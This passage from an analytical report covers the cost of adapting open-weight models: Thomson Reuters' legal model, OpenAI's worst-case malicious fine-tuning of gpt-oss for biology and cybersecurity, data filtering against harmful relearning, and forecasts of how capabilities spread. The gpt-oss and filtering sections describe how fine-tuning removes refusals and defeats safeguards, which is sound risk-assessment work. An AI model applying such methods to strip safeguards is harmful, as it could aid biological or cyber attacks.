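| Reinforcement learning, two rounds | 50,500 | 57% |

The first stage, developed with Imperial College London, dealt mainly with slanted answers on contested political topics. Researchers found and weakened a direction in the model's internal activity that separated sensitive prompts from neutral ones. They then used preference tuning to favour answers that followed a publicly written set of principles. The result was an intermediate model called Snowdon.

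Thomson Reuters and its partner DatologyAI reduced more than 19 trillion tokens of public and private text to 200 billion for continued pretraining. About a third came from Thomson Reuters' own documents, a third was synthetic text based on them, and a third was general material meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The synthetic text included court opinions rewritten as lessons with questions and answers.

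Preference tuning then trained the model to choose better answers and use research tools. Reinforcement learning on legal research tasks rewarded claims that the model's cited sources supported. In the first round of reinforcement learning on a smaller version of Thomson, the share of supported claims rose from 47% to 65%, and the share of claims without any citation fell from 13% to about 1%.

The final run took three weeks, and Chen and colleagues put its cost at under $450,000, or about $5 per chip-hour. Their operation count is less reliable. They report 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP for continued pretraining, 12 times what the standard formula gives for 17 billion active parameters and 200 billion tokens. A second pass over the data would only halve the gap. They also assume 85% utilisation, far above the usual range, based on measurements from the smaller model. These problems do not affect the dollar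 figure, which depends on chip-hours.

### Why simple fine-tuning was not enough

Thomson Reuters tried cheaper methods first. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports, from an interview with technology chief Joel Hron, that low-rank adaptation improved the tasks it targeted while other abilities got worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model stores many abilities in the same parameters, so changes that help with contracts can make it worse at mathematics or other languages.

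Specialist fine-tuning is particularly likely to weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) explains that Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan identified this loss in 2024 as the main contributor to forgetting during such fine-tuning. A lawyer who asks for a particular format and jurisdiction gains little from a model that knows more law but ignores the request.

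Chen and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning quickly damaged the model's general abilities even when they mixed in a broad range of other examples, so they dropped it as a separate stage. They also tried to make continued pretraining change the model less by using low-rank adaptation, smaller adjustments or fewer tokens. Each method protected the model's general abilities but reduced how much it learned about law to a similar extent. After post-training, none of these models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining.

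The team had more success by training hard and then undoing part of the change. It averaged the parameters from before and after continued pretraining:

merged model = *w* × trained parameters + (1 − *w*) × original parameters

A small *w* keeps more of the original model. The researchers varied the size of the adjustments, the number of tokens (from 20 billion to 200 billion) and *w* (from 0.1 to 1). Intensive training followed by a merge that kept relatively little of the change gave the best combination of legal and general ability. The researchers report this advantage only in standardised scores, which do not convert into points on a test.

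This method requires a full-size training run, even though averaging then removes most of the run's effect. A specialist model that must also remain good at everything else can therefore cost far more than a small fine-tuning job.

### What Thomson gained

Thomson improved on its base model in most areas, but by less than its headline average suggests:

| Area | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
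|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.0% | 78.5% | 79.5% |
| Law | 73.3% | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| Tax | 81.9% | 85.1% | 86.3% |
| Journalism research | 77.2% | 80.9% | 82.3% |
| General abilities | 73.5% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Coding, part of general abilities | 43.9% | 39.9% | 57.4% |

Half of the overall gain comes from two of the 24 categories in the average, political neutrality and long documents. Most of the improvement in both was already present in Snowdon, before any legal training. Without long documents, the general average rises only from 76.0% to 76.9%, which is still evidence that the team largely avoided forgetting. Coding got worse. Thomson's score on one test of following precise instructions also fell, from 91.4% to 89.9%, although its broader instruction-following score rose.

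The gains in law are more convincing because they appear on public tests too. Thomson's score rose from 70.6% to 85.7% on the software company Harvey's benchmark of long legal tasks, and from 86.8% to 90.8% on questions from the American bar exam. Its score on a set of law-school exam questions stayed at about 83%.

Kardos-Nyheim emphasises citations. With access to Thomson Reuters' legal databases, Thomson scored 0.83 on whether sources supported its claims, compared with 0.65 and 0.68 for leading models that searched the open web. But when Chen and colleagues gave every model the same research tools, the unmodified Qwen model scored 0.85 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.86. The citation advantage therefore came from the databases, not the training. Training did help Thomson cover more of what a good answer needed, raising its completeness score from 0.82 to 0.87.

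The same problem affects a blind comparison in which 35 attorney-editors judged answers to 3,035 requests. Depending on the rival, they preferred Thomson in 53% to 62% of cases and the rival in 29% to 33%. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals had only the web, so the result reflects the whole product, not the model alone. The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base* notes that the company based its claim to match the leading models on its own evaluation.

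### Staff, experts and data

Thomson Reuters (2026) confirms that it invested $40 million in Thomson, "covering talent and compute". Chen and colleagues also put the total at about $40 million, including payments to outside experts and suppliers. They say most of it went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse. The final run accounts for about 1%.

The company has not published a breakdown, so this one is a rough estimate. Lorica describes a two-year effort by about 30 scientists and engineers. At $330,000 a year each, they would cost $20 million, half of the total. Chen and colleagues date the project's first experiments with Qwen3.5 to three months before completion. The team never had more than 368 B200s, and running all of them for those three months would cost about $4 million at the final run's hourly price. That leaves roughly $16 million for legal experts,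 data suppliers and earlier computing.

It also suggests that the earlier multiplier of 2 for a large adaptation may be too low. If the cluster was busy throughout those three months, it did nine times as much computing as the final run required. Some of that computing produced the smaller Thomson model, which took 35,000 chip-hours.

Legal expertise is expensive because it takes experienced people's time. Senior lawyers spent months working full-time to list what a good answer to a hard research question must contain. Others spent thousands of hours choosing between two answers at a time, and experts prepared more than 11,000 test items. At an assumed $150 an hour, 5,000 hours of a lawyer's time alone would cost $750,000, more than the final training run.

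Experts disagree, so more hours do not automatically produce better data. Kardos-Nyheim cites the LEXam benchmark, in which three legal experts marked the same answers out of ten and differed by almost two points on average. A model trained on such marks learns a blend of incompatible standards. Thomson Reuters therefore had to calibrate its annotators, monitor their agreement and rewrite unclear instructions, which added to the cost of each usable example.

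The $40 million excludes the cost of creating the archive, which Thomson Reuters and its predecessors built over 175 years. The company has used less than 10% of it so far. Neither the company's announcement nor the technical report includes the price of Safe Sign, the start-up it bought in August 2024 to form much of the research team. A newcomer without an archive or in-house lawyers would need to license or create the data, so the $40 million is a poor estimate of what the same model would cost someone else.

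Kardos-Nyheim concludes that "the compute is not the binding constraint". That conclusion is convenient for a company whose main assets are its archive and its experts, but the accounts support it for this kind of adaptation. It does not hold for every adaptation, since Cursor may have spent tens of millions of dollars on compute alone for Composer.

### Comparing projects three years apart

The final runs had very different prices but used almost the same amount of chip capacity:

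| | BloombergGPT | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, chip-hours | 650,000 on A100s | 88,000 on B200s |
| Operations at the chips' peak speed | 7.3 × 10²³ | 7.1 × 10²³ |
| Cost of the final run | $2.67 million | under $450,000 |
| Specialist tokens used | about 290 billion | about 130 billion |
| Staff | 9 authors | up to 36 technical staff |
| Total project cost | not published | about $40 million |

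A B200 has about seven times the peak speed of an A100 but costs only slightly more per hour in these two estimates. The sixfold difference in cost between the final runs is therefore due to cheaper computing, not the choice of route. With 2026 hardware, Bloomberg could have repeated its training from scratch for roughly the price of Thomson's adaptation, but the model would still have been weak by current standards. Late in its training, BloombergGPT scored about 39% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Thomson's base model scored 88% on a harder version of the test.

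Thomson Reuters would have had to pay for much more pretraining to start from a comparable base. At the H100 prices used earlier, pretraining a model with 17 billion active parameters would cost about $160,000 per trillion tokens. If Alibaba used 40 trillion tokens, the final pretraining run would have cost about $6.5 million. Including a follower's whole research programme brings the total to between $26 million and $52 million, similar to what Thomson Reuters spent on everything else.

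The table cannot show which route gives a better specialist model for the same money. Bloomberg did not have the choice Thomson Reuters had, because the open models of 2022 were much weaker and did not reason at length. The companies also worked in different fields, used different tests and counted different expenses. Neither company ran a fair comparison, which would give two teams the same specialist data and budget in the same year and have one adapt an open model while the other trained from scratch.

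### When a better general model arrives

*FinGPT* warned in 2023 that a financial model can quickly become outdated and that retraining one like BloombergGPT is expensive. Stronger general models could also make BloombergGPT outdated. Bloomberg had committed to one design and one set of parameters, so it would have had to pay for pretraining again to upgrade to a stronger model.

Thomson Reuters changed its base model many times over several years. It must repeat the training each time, but a final run costs less than $450,000, so the company can afford to switch whenever a much better open model appears.

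An adapted model still risks being overtaken by a general one. Qwen3.5 was roughly level with the leading models of November 2025, and Chen and colleagues say their training advanced it by as much as seven months of progress. When Thomson came out, its main comparison table was already missing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Hron told SiliconANGLE that Thomson needs to lead only in law, which is more realistic than leading in every field. But the general model Opus 4.8 was already level with Thomson on the legal average.

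Thomson Reuters limits its risk by using its Thomson model only where it is good value. According to Lorica, the model handles 5% to 10% of the AI processing in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large collections of documents. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google remain available for other work. The company can therefore adopt a better general model as soon as one appears, but Thomson's $40 million cost is spread over less work.

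## OpenAI's test of how far gpt-oss could be fine-tuned

Cursor and Thomson Reuters adapted open models to build products, but somebody else might adapt one to help with an attack, and a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In August 2025, before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers fine-tuned the model for harmful abilities and measured the result to find out how dangerous a well-funded outsider could make it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

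The OpenAI team looked for the most harmful capability that anyone could train into gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. Developers had usually judged the risk of an open release by how often the model refused harmful requests, but further training can remove those refusals. OpenAI's safety policy also tracks AI's ability to improve itself, but the team judged that gpt-oss was far from the policy's threshold in that area and that fine-tuning would not close the gap.

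OpenAI calls that threshold "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond the help they could get elsewhere.

### The assumed outsider

OpenAI's researchers played the part of an imagined outsider that has technical expertise, good reinforcement-learning software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They applied the company's best reinforcement-learning methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

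At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million buys 500,000 hours on an H100, more than three times the chip-hours DeepSeek used for R1's whole reasoning stage. The same $1 million would pay for Thomson's final run twice. The upper part of the seven-figure range would cover the final runs of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 together, so the main obstacles to such an outsider training from scratch are the experiments and expertise behind a run, not its price.

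The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, the successor to OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI had placed o3 below "High" in both areas. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's updated R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and with human experts where scores existed.

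### What the fine-tuned model could do

Fine-tuning helped in biology and made little difference in cybersecurity:

| Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | clearly better on many tests | slightly better, within the margin of error |
| o3 | one point better on one internal test, worse on the other three | never better |
| Other open models | generally the most capable | not compared |
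| Human experts | better on some tests, worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures | no human scores |

The model improved in biology partly because it stopped refusing to answer. It beat o3 on only one test, where their scores were nearly equal, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a result in which gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below o3. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. The fine-tuned model's average score on these was similar to o3's and about three to five points higher than that of DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

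The hardest cybersecurity tests required a model to carry out a whole operation in a simulated network. Every model scored zero on these without hints. Other ways of improving the results, such as choosing the best of several attempts at each step, added at most four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase open models' capabilities in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Because the team did not fine-tune the other open models, the comparison understates how capable those models could become and probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added.

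### A fixed budget instead of a fixed capability

Most cost forecasts start from a capability threshold and estimate the budget needed to reach it. OpenAI's test fixes the adapter's budget and measures the capability reached. A result of one kind can still tell a forecaster something about the other. If *B* is the budget, and the best model an outsider can make with it falls short of the threshold, then

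cost of reaching the threshold from this base model > *B*

This means that reaching "High" with gpt-oss in August 2025 would have cost more than the assumed budget. The test does not show how much more, or whether any amount of fine-tuning would have been enough.

The method has practical advantages. It needs no curve relating compute to test scores, and it correctly counts the base model as free, because the outsider downloads it. A security analyst may also find it easier to guess what a hostile group can spend than to predict the cost of a capability no open model has yet shown.

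If Wallace and colleagues had reached "High", they would have proved that the budget was sufficient. Their failure puts a lower limit on the cost only if they spent the whole budget and got as much out of it as anybody could. They do not give the cost of their runs in the main text. If they spent only $200,000 on computing, their result is weak evidence of what an outsider could do with $5 million.

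The study did not repeat the test at several budgets, so it doesn't show whether scores were still rising at the end of the budget. The closest it comes is an estimate for the hardest set of computer security competition problems. The team calculated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of them at least once. That many attempts may be practical for someone working on a private copy of a program, but on a live system they would probably reveal the attacker.

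### Whether OpenAI's team stands for an outsider

Few outsiders could match OpenAI's researchers and training software, so the test may overstate what an attacker could do. The team notes that just assembling some of its training data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

The test may also understate the risk. The team admits that its training dataset was small and left out many relevant skills, that its tools were simple, and that additional pretraining might have achieved more than reinforcement learning did. Only one team made one set of attempts, whereas any group can work on the published model for as long as copies exist. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, so it had less reason than an attacker to keep trying after a disappointing result. SecureBio's involvement makes the scores more credible, but it can't show that the team trained the model as hard as possible.

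It is reasonable to assume a single, very capable outsider when estimating the worst case, because one such group can modify a model for many others. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide outsiders into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They point out that an ordinary user does not need to modify a model, since a stronger group can do so and publish the result. Only that group pays for the modification, and later users pay just to run the model.

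### Better methods and stronger base models

Although the parameters of gpt-oss are fixed, better methods of adapting it will make the 2025 result obsolete, probably at different speeds in the two areas. In the open-weight model scores discussed earlier, better post-training kept raising results in competition mathematics but hardly changed results on knowledge tests. Wallace and colleagues think many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, which suggests that the limit in biology may last longer.

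The cybersecurity result looks less durable. In most of the failures, the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, which had little to do with security. The team was not surprised that fine-tuning did not fix this, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent. Later projects, such as Cursor's with Kimi K2.5, got much more from further training of this kind, although Cursor may have spent well over a seven-figure sum. Reflection AI reports that Beam kept improving as the company added reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau.

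OpenAI's result can stop holding as soon as someone releases a stronger open-weight model. The non-profit SaferAI found that by 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GPT-5.5 is a much later model than o3, so an outsider could probably download a more capable model than OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss without paying for any training. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the sensitive tasks in the evaluation. But the strongest open models are much larger than gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues expect the cost of running and fine-tuning them to limit the most serious misuse to well-resourced groups.

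A developer who compares a new model only with existing open ones can overlook progress that accumulates over several releases. If each release scores three points above the best open model before it, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after five releases the best open model scores 15 points higher. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

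### Tests of open models in 2026

Few developers have repeated this test. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of no frontier open-weight model except gpt-oss whose developer had reported one before release. At least one other developer has now done so. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning variants of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models to assess the risk of publishing them. Outside testers found no capability in either model that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed.

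Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, call worst-case tests with hostile fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases. The UK AI Security Institute recommends giving auditors full access to a model, because testing only its answers cannot show what modification would do. Z.ai let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Releasing a model in stages gives a developer time to change its mind, but it doesn't measure what someone could achieve by modifying the model.

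Reflection AI published detailed biology and chemistry results for Beam, but only for the model as the company trained it. On a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, Beam and 12 other open models, including gpt-oss, scored between 48% and 61%. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median human expert. OpenAI's study used an earlier version of this test, so its scores are not directly comparable with these.

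A small trial by Reflection AI also shows how far such scores are from the "High" threshold, which concerns help to novices. Twenty people without a scientific background had five hours to plan a hypothetical biological project using either Beam or Kimi K3. Nine of the ten who used Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used Kimi K3. The trial was too small to compare the two models and involved no laboratory work, but it suggests that a model can beat experts on written questions while giving most novices little practical help, at least before anyone has fine-tuned it for the purpose.

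### Cheaper fine-tuning and wider access

Two years before OpenAI's test, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argued in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that the falling cost of adaptation is dangerous. For small groups that already want to carry out an attack, a cheaper model lowers the cost of trying without changing what they hope to gain, so more of them will find an attack worthwhile. Governments can use cheap fine-tuning too, but Chan and colleagues doubt that it helps them as much, because identifying an attacker often depends on having sensors in the right place and punishing one depends on jurisdiction, neither of which a better model provides.

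They describe two ways adaptation can become more accessible. It can become cheaper in total, as with one technique that cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. Groups can also share the cost by training across many separate computers. One such method they cite used a network 100 times slower than a data centre's, but training took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long.

OpenAI's result limits where this argument applies. If a group with a seven-figure budget cannot fine-tune a base model to a dangerous threshold, a tenfold drop in the cost of fine-tuning will not let poorer groups do it. The argument becomes important once some open model can reach that threshold, because each further fall in cost then lets more people reach it. Chan and colleagues similarly said that their argument applied more to the next generation of models than to those of 2023. They were also unsure whether a hostile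 group could obtain the necessary training data.

Pretraining is getting cheaper too, which could eventually make any capability widely available even if nobody publishes a model. Chan and colleagues argue that this would take long enough for society to prepare its defences. If GPT-4 cost $100 million and the cost halved every nine months, it would take about 12 years to fall to $1,000.

The length of the wait depends on the developer's budget. At the same rate, the cost would fall in only five years to $1 million, which OpenAI's imagined outsider could afford. The nine-month figure comes from research on image recognition, and the cost of matching a given language model may fall faster. But open releases such as R1 have shortened the wait far more than cheaper pretraining has.

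### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can try to make harmful adaptation require more training by removing dangerous material before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models stayed weak on that subject even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas most earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not measurably harm the models' other abilities.

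The financial barrier is still low. By the standard formula, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about ten H100-hours, which cost about $20. Casper and colleagues likewise estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Any real protection must come from the difficulty of finding suitable data, and they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

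Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of filtering training data in terms of compute. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing whole documents left the largest model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 30 times less compute. When they removed individual words and phrases instead, the factor was more than 7,000. These factors are compute-equivalent gains in reverse. They differ from the compute needed to undo the filter, because fine-tuning can use medical text alone. The larger the model, the smaller the share of its pretraining compute this fine-tuning took.

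Filtering had less effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This may be because halving the data is much milder than removing it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes an entire scientific field. Filtering is harder to apply in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

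Filtering also cannot stop a user from supplying the information that was removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous material when it appeared in the prompt, as it might after a web search. A second safeguard helped against this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

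## How many actors can reach a threshold, and when

An actor who can't afford a capability today may be able to afford it in a few years, because the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how this spreads access. It treats performance as the result of two conversions:

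performance = *a*(*h*(investment))

The function *h* gives the number of computing operations that a given amount of money buys, which rises as chips get cheaper. The function *a* gives the performance that a given number of operations achieves, which rises as researchers find better training methods.

An improvement in either function lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The improvement also raises the performance that a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. The largest developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they discover new capabilities first and stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

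The leaders' advantage tends to grow, because they raise their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run and a small developer spends $1 million. If costs fall threefold a year, the small developer can reproduce the leader's model after 4.2 years. But if the leader's spending grows 2.4 times a year over that period, the rate Cottier and colleagues found for frontier runs, and the small developer's stays the same, the spending gap widens from 100-fold to almost 4,000-fold.

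Smaller developers can catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further investment gained the leaders little. The model is also limited as a forecasting tool because it measures performance by quantities such as prediction error, which fall smoothly with investment, whereas practical abilities can appear abruptly. A forecaster can therefore know how fast costs are falling and still misjudge when a particular ability will become affordable.

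### How fast the price falls

The simplest way to measure the fall is to compare what two developers paid for similar performance at different times:

| Fixed capability | Earlier cost | Later cost | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images with 93% accuracy | $1,000 in 2017 | $5 in 2021 | 3.8-fold |
| GPT-3's performance | $4.6 million in 2020 | a tenth of that in 2022 | 3.2-fold |
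| GPT-4's performance | about $80 million in March 2023 | $5.6 million in December 2024 | 4.4-fold |

The first two comparisons come from Pilz and colleagues, and the GPT-3 figure relies on a claim by the company Mosaic. The third compares the earlier rental estimate for GPT-4 with DeepSeek's published cost for V3. It probably understates the fall in cost, because V3 is the better model. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and the original GPT-4 at 126 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

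Another approach is to estimate separately how fast chips and training methods improve, then multiply the two rates. Pilz and colleagues report that chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, while the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates cut the cost of reaching that level by a factor of 3.6 a year.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median growth in performance per dollar of only 1.3 times a year, because chips have become more expensive as well as faster. For improvements in training methods, it cites estimates of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Together, these rates imply that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 2.3 to 6.9 each year. Epoch AI's more recent figure for chips, 1.49 times a year, would raise both ends of that range slightly, but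 the uncertainty about training methods matters far more.

A small developer may not get the full benefit of these improvements. Epoch AI notes that some innovations, including the Transformer design behind modern language models, save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Leading developers also don't publish everything they learn. But a small developer can train on a stronger model's answers, which may cut its costs faster than better methods alone would.

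With a known rate, a short formula gives the wait until a training run fits a budget:

wait in years = ln(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

For a capability that costs $100 million today and an actor with $1 million, the range of rates makes a difference of several years:

| Fall in cost per year | Wait, final run only | Wait if experiments and staff multiply the cost by four |
|---|---|---|
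| 2.3-fold | 5.5 years | 7.2 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 5.5 years |
| 6.9-fold | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |

A threefold fall in cost each year is a reasonable and slightly cautious central assumption. The fourfold multiplier for experiments adds $300 million to today's cost, but at that rate it delays the date by only 1.3 years. A mistake about experiments therefore usually affects the date less than a mistake about the rate of progress.

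### How many models will pass a compute level

Epoch AI has also forecast how many models will exceed given amounts of training compute. It first projects the compute of each future year's largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of the run. It then assigns smaller amounts of compute to the year's other models, following the pattern of models released since 2010. In the median scenario, the compute of the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, and the number of notable models released each year grows by 18%.

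The first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. At the chip price and utilisation used in earlier examples, that much compute costs about $160 million. The projected number of notable models above this level rises quickly:

| Start of year | Conservative scenario | Median scenario | Aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
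| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Raising the threshold tenfold adds surprisingly little time before many models exceed it. In the median scenario, the first models above 10²⁷ FLOP appear about a year after the first above 10²⁶, and more than 100 models exceed 10²⁷ by 2030. The scenarios differ more at 10²⁸ FLOP, which a model first exceeds in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on how much companies invest. These projections are from May 2025 and are hard to check now that leading developers disclose so little.

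The counts do not translate directly into a number of actors because one company can release several models. Epoch AI leaves forecasting the number of developers to future work. The projections also include only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or widely used. At least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, but only 156 of them were notable.

Counting models above a fixed compute level also understates how quickly a given capability spreads. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²³ FLOP three years later. Many models with the capability would then fall below the compute level and not be counted. The forecast also leaves out adaptations, because it counts a base model and everything trained from it as one model. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3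 and R1 once.

### How far behind open models are

For an actor who plans to adapt an existing model, the date depends mainly on when somebody publishes a good enough one. Several groups measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as well as or better than an open model to the day the open model's weights became public. It uses an index built by the testing company Artificial Analysis for comparisons over time. Epoch AI uses its own index and averages the lag over every day from January to late May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin.

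Two government bodies have made their own comparisons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compares models on its private set of evaluations. *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, from dig.watch, reports an earlier CAISI result. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tests models on cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers the same subject, using a specialised version of Epoch AI's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete.

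| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best available, early 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| dig.watch | General ability | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Best available | 4.4 months |
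| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Part of the spread comes from how each group defines catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of four months would become six if the open model had to have the higher score. Its data also show an average gap of 8 index points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about seven months. For a threshold that requires a definite score, six or seven months is the safer estimate.

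The lag also changes from day to day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. On that date, the best open model from a US developer, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag shows no clear long-term trend. Epoch AI found a slightly shorter average lag, three months, for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. But in cybersecurity, AISI found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025. At the time of that finding, no open model had matched the large advances of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026.

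Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones may be too low for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Developers of closed models also hold back some of their strongest models, so they may have reached a given level months before anyone outside could measure it.

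Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, was the first that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and they do not say that the two models are equally good.

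Some abilities take longer to spread than a general index suggests. Kimi K3 did well on general rankings in July 2026, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest closed models at cybersecurity. A forecaster should therefore use the lag for the ability that defines the threshold, if anyone has measured it.

### Why access jumps on release day

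The cost of training from scratch falls gradually, so new actors can afford it a few at a time. The cost of obtaining a base model falls to zero on the day its weights are published. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, outsiders could use the model but not train it. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, which would let companies and governments customise the model and run it on their own systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

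Suppose ten organisations can spend $100 million on a model, and the number rises tenfold each time the sum falls tenfold. If training from scratch costs $100 million today and the cost falls threefold a year, it will be $58 million after six months, and 17 organisations will be able to afford it. If someone then publishes a model that can be fine-tuned to the same capability for $500,000, the number rises to 2,000. This distribution of budgets is invented, but any distribution with many more small actors than large ones gives the same kind of jump.

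If the published model is already past the threshold, nobody needs to train anything, and access depends only on the cost of running the model. This access is permanent, because the developer can't recall the copies.

### A worked forecast

The actor with $1 million would have to wait 4.2 years to train from scratch, or 5.5 years if experiments and staff multiply the cost by four. If an open model close to the threshold is released after six months and costs $500,000 to adapt, the wait falls to six months. Cutting the adaptation cost to $5,000 would not shorten this wait, because the actor can already afford to adapt the model as soon as it is released.

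Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Wait |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| The open model appears after 2 months | 2 months |
| The open model appears after 12 months | 12 months |
| The adaptation costs $5 million at release | 2.0 years |
| The adaptation costs $20 million at release | 3.2 years |
| The first open model is inadequate, but one 7 index points better is enough | about 1 year |
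| Nobody ever publishes a suitable model | 5.5 years |

The rows for $5 million and $20 million assume that adaptation also gets three times cheaper each year. But an actor whose base model is far from the threshold can usually do better by waiting for a stronger base model than by waiting for cheaper adaptation. If open models keep pace with the frontier's 14 index points a year, a base 7 points better arrives after about six months. In most cases, distance from the threshold therefore delays an actor by one or two model generations, even when no affordable amount of fine-tuning would be enough. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss fits this pattern, since its limits applied to one base model and stronger ones soon followed.

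If experiments double the cost of adaptation in the example, as suggested earlier for a large project, adaptation will use the actor's entire $1 million budget, leaving nothing for staff.

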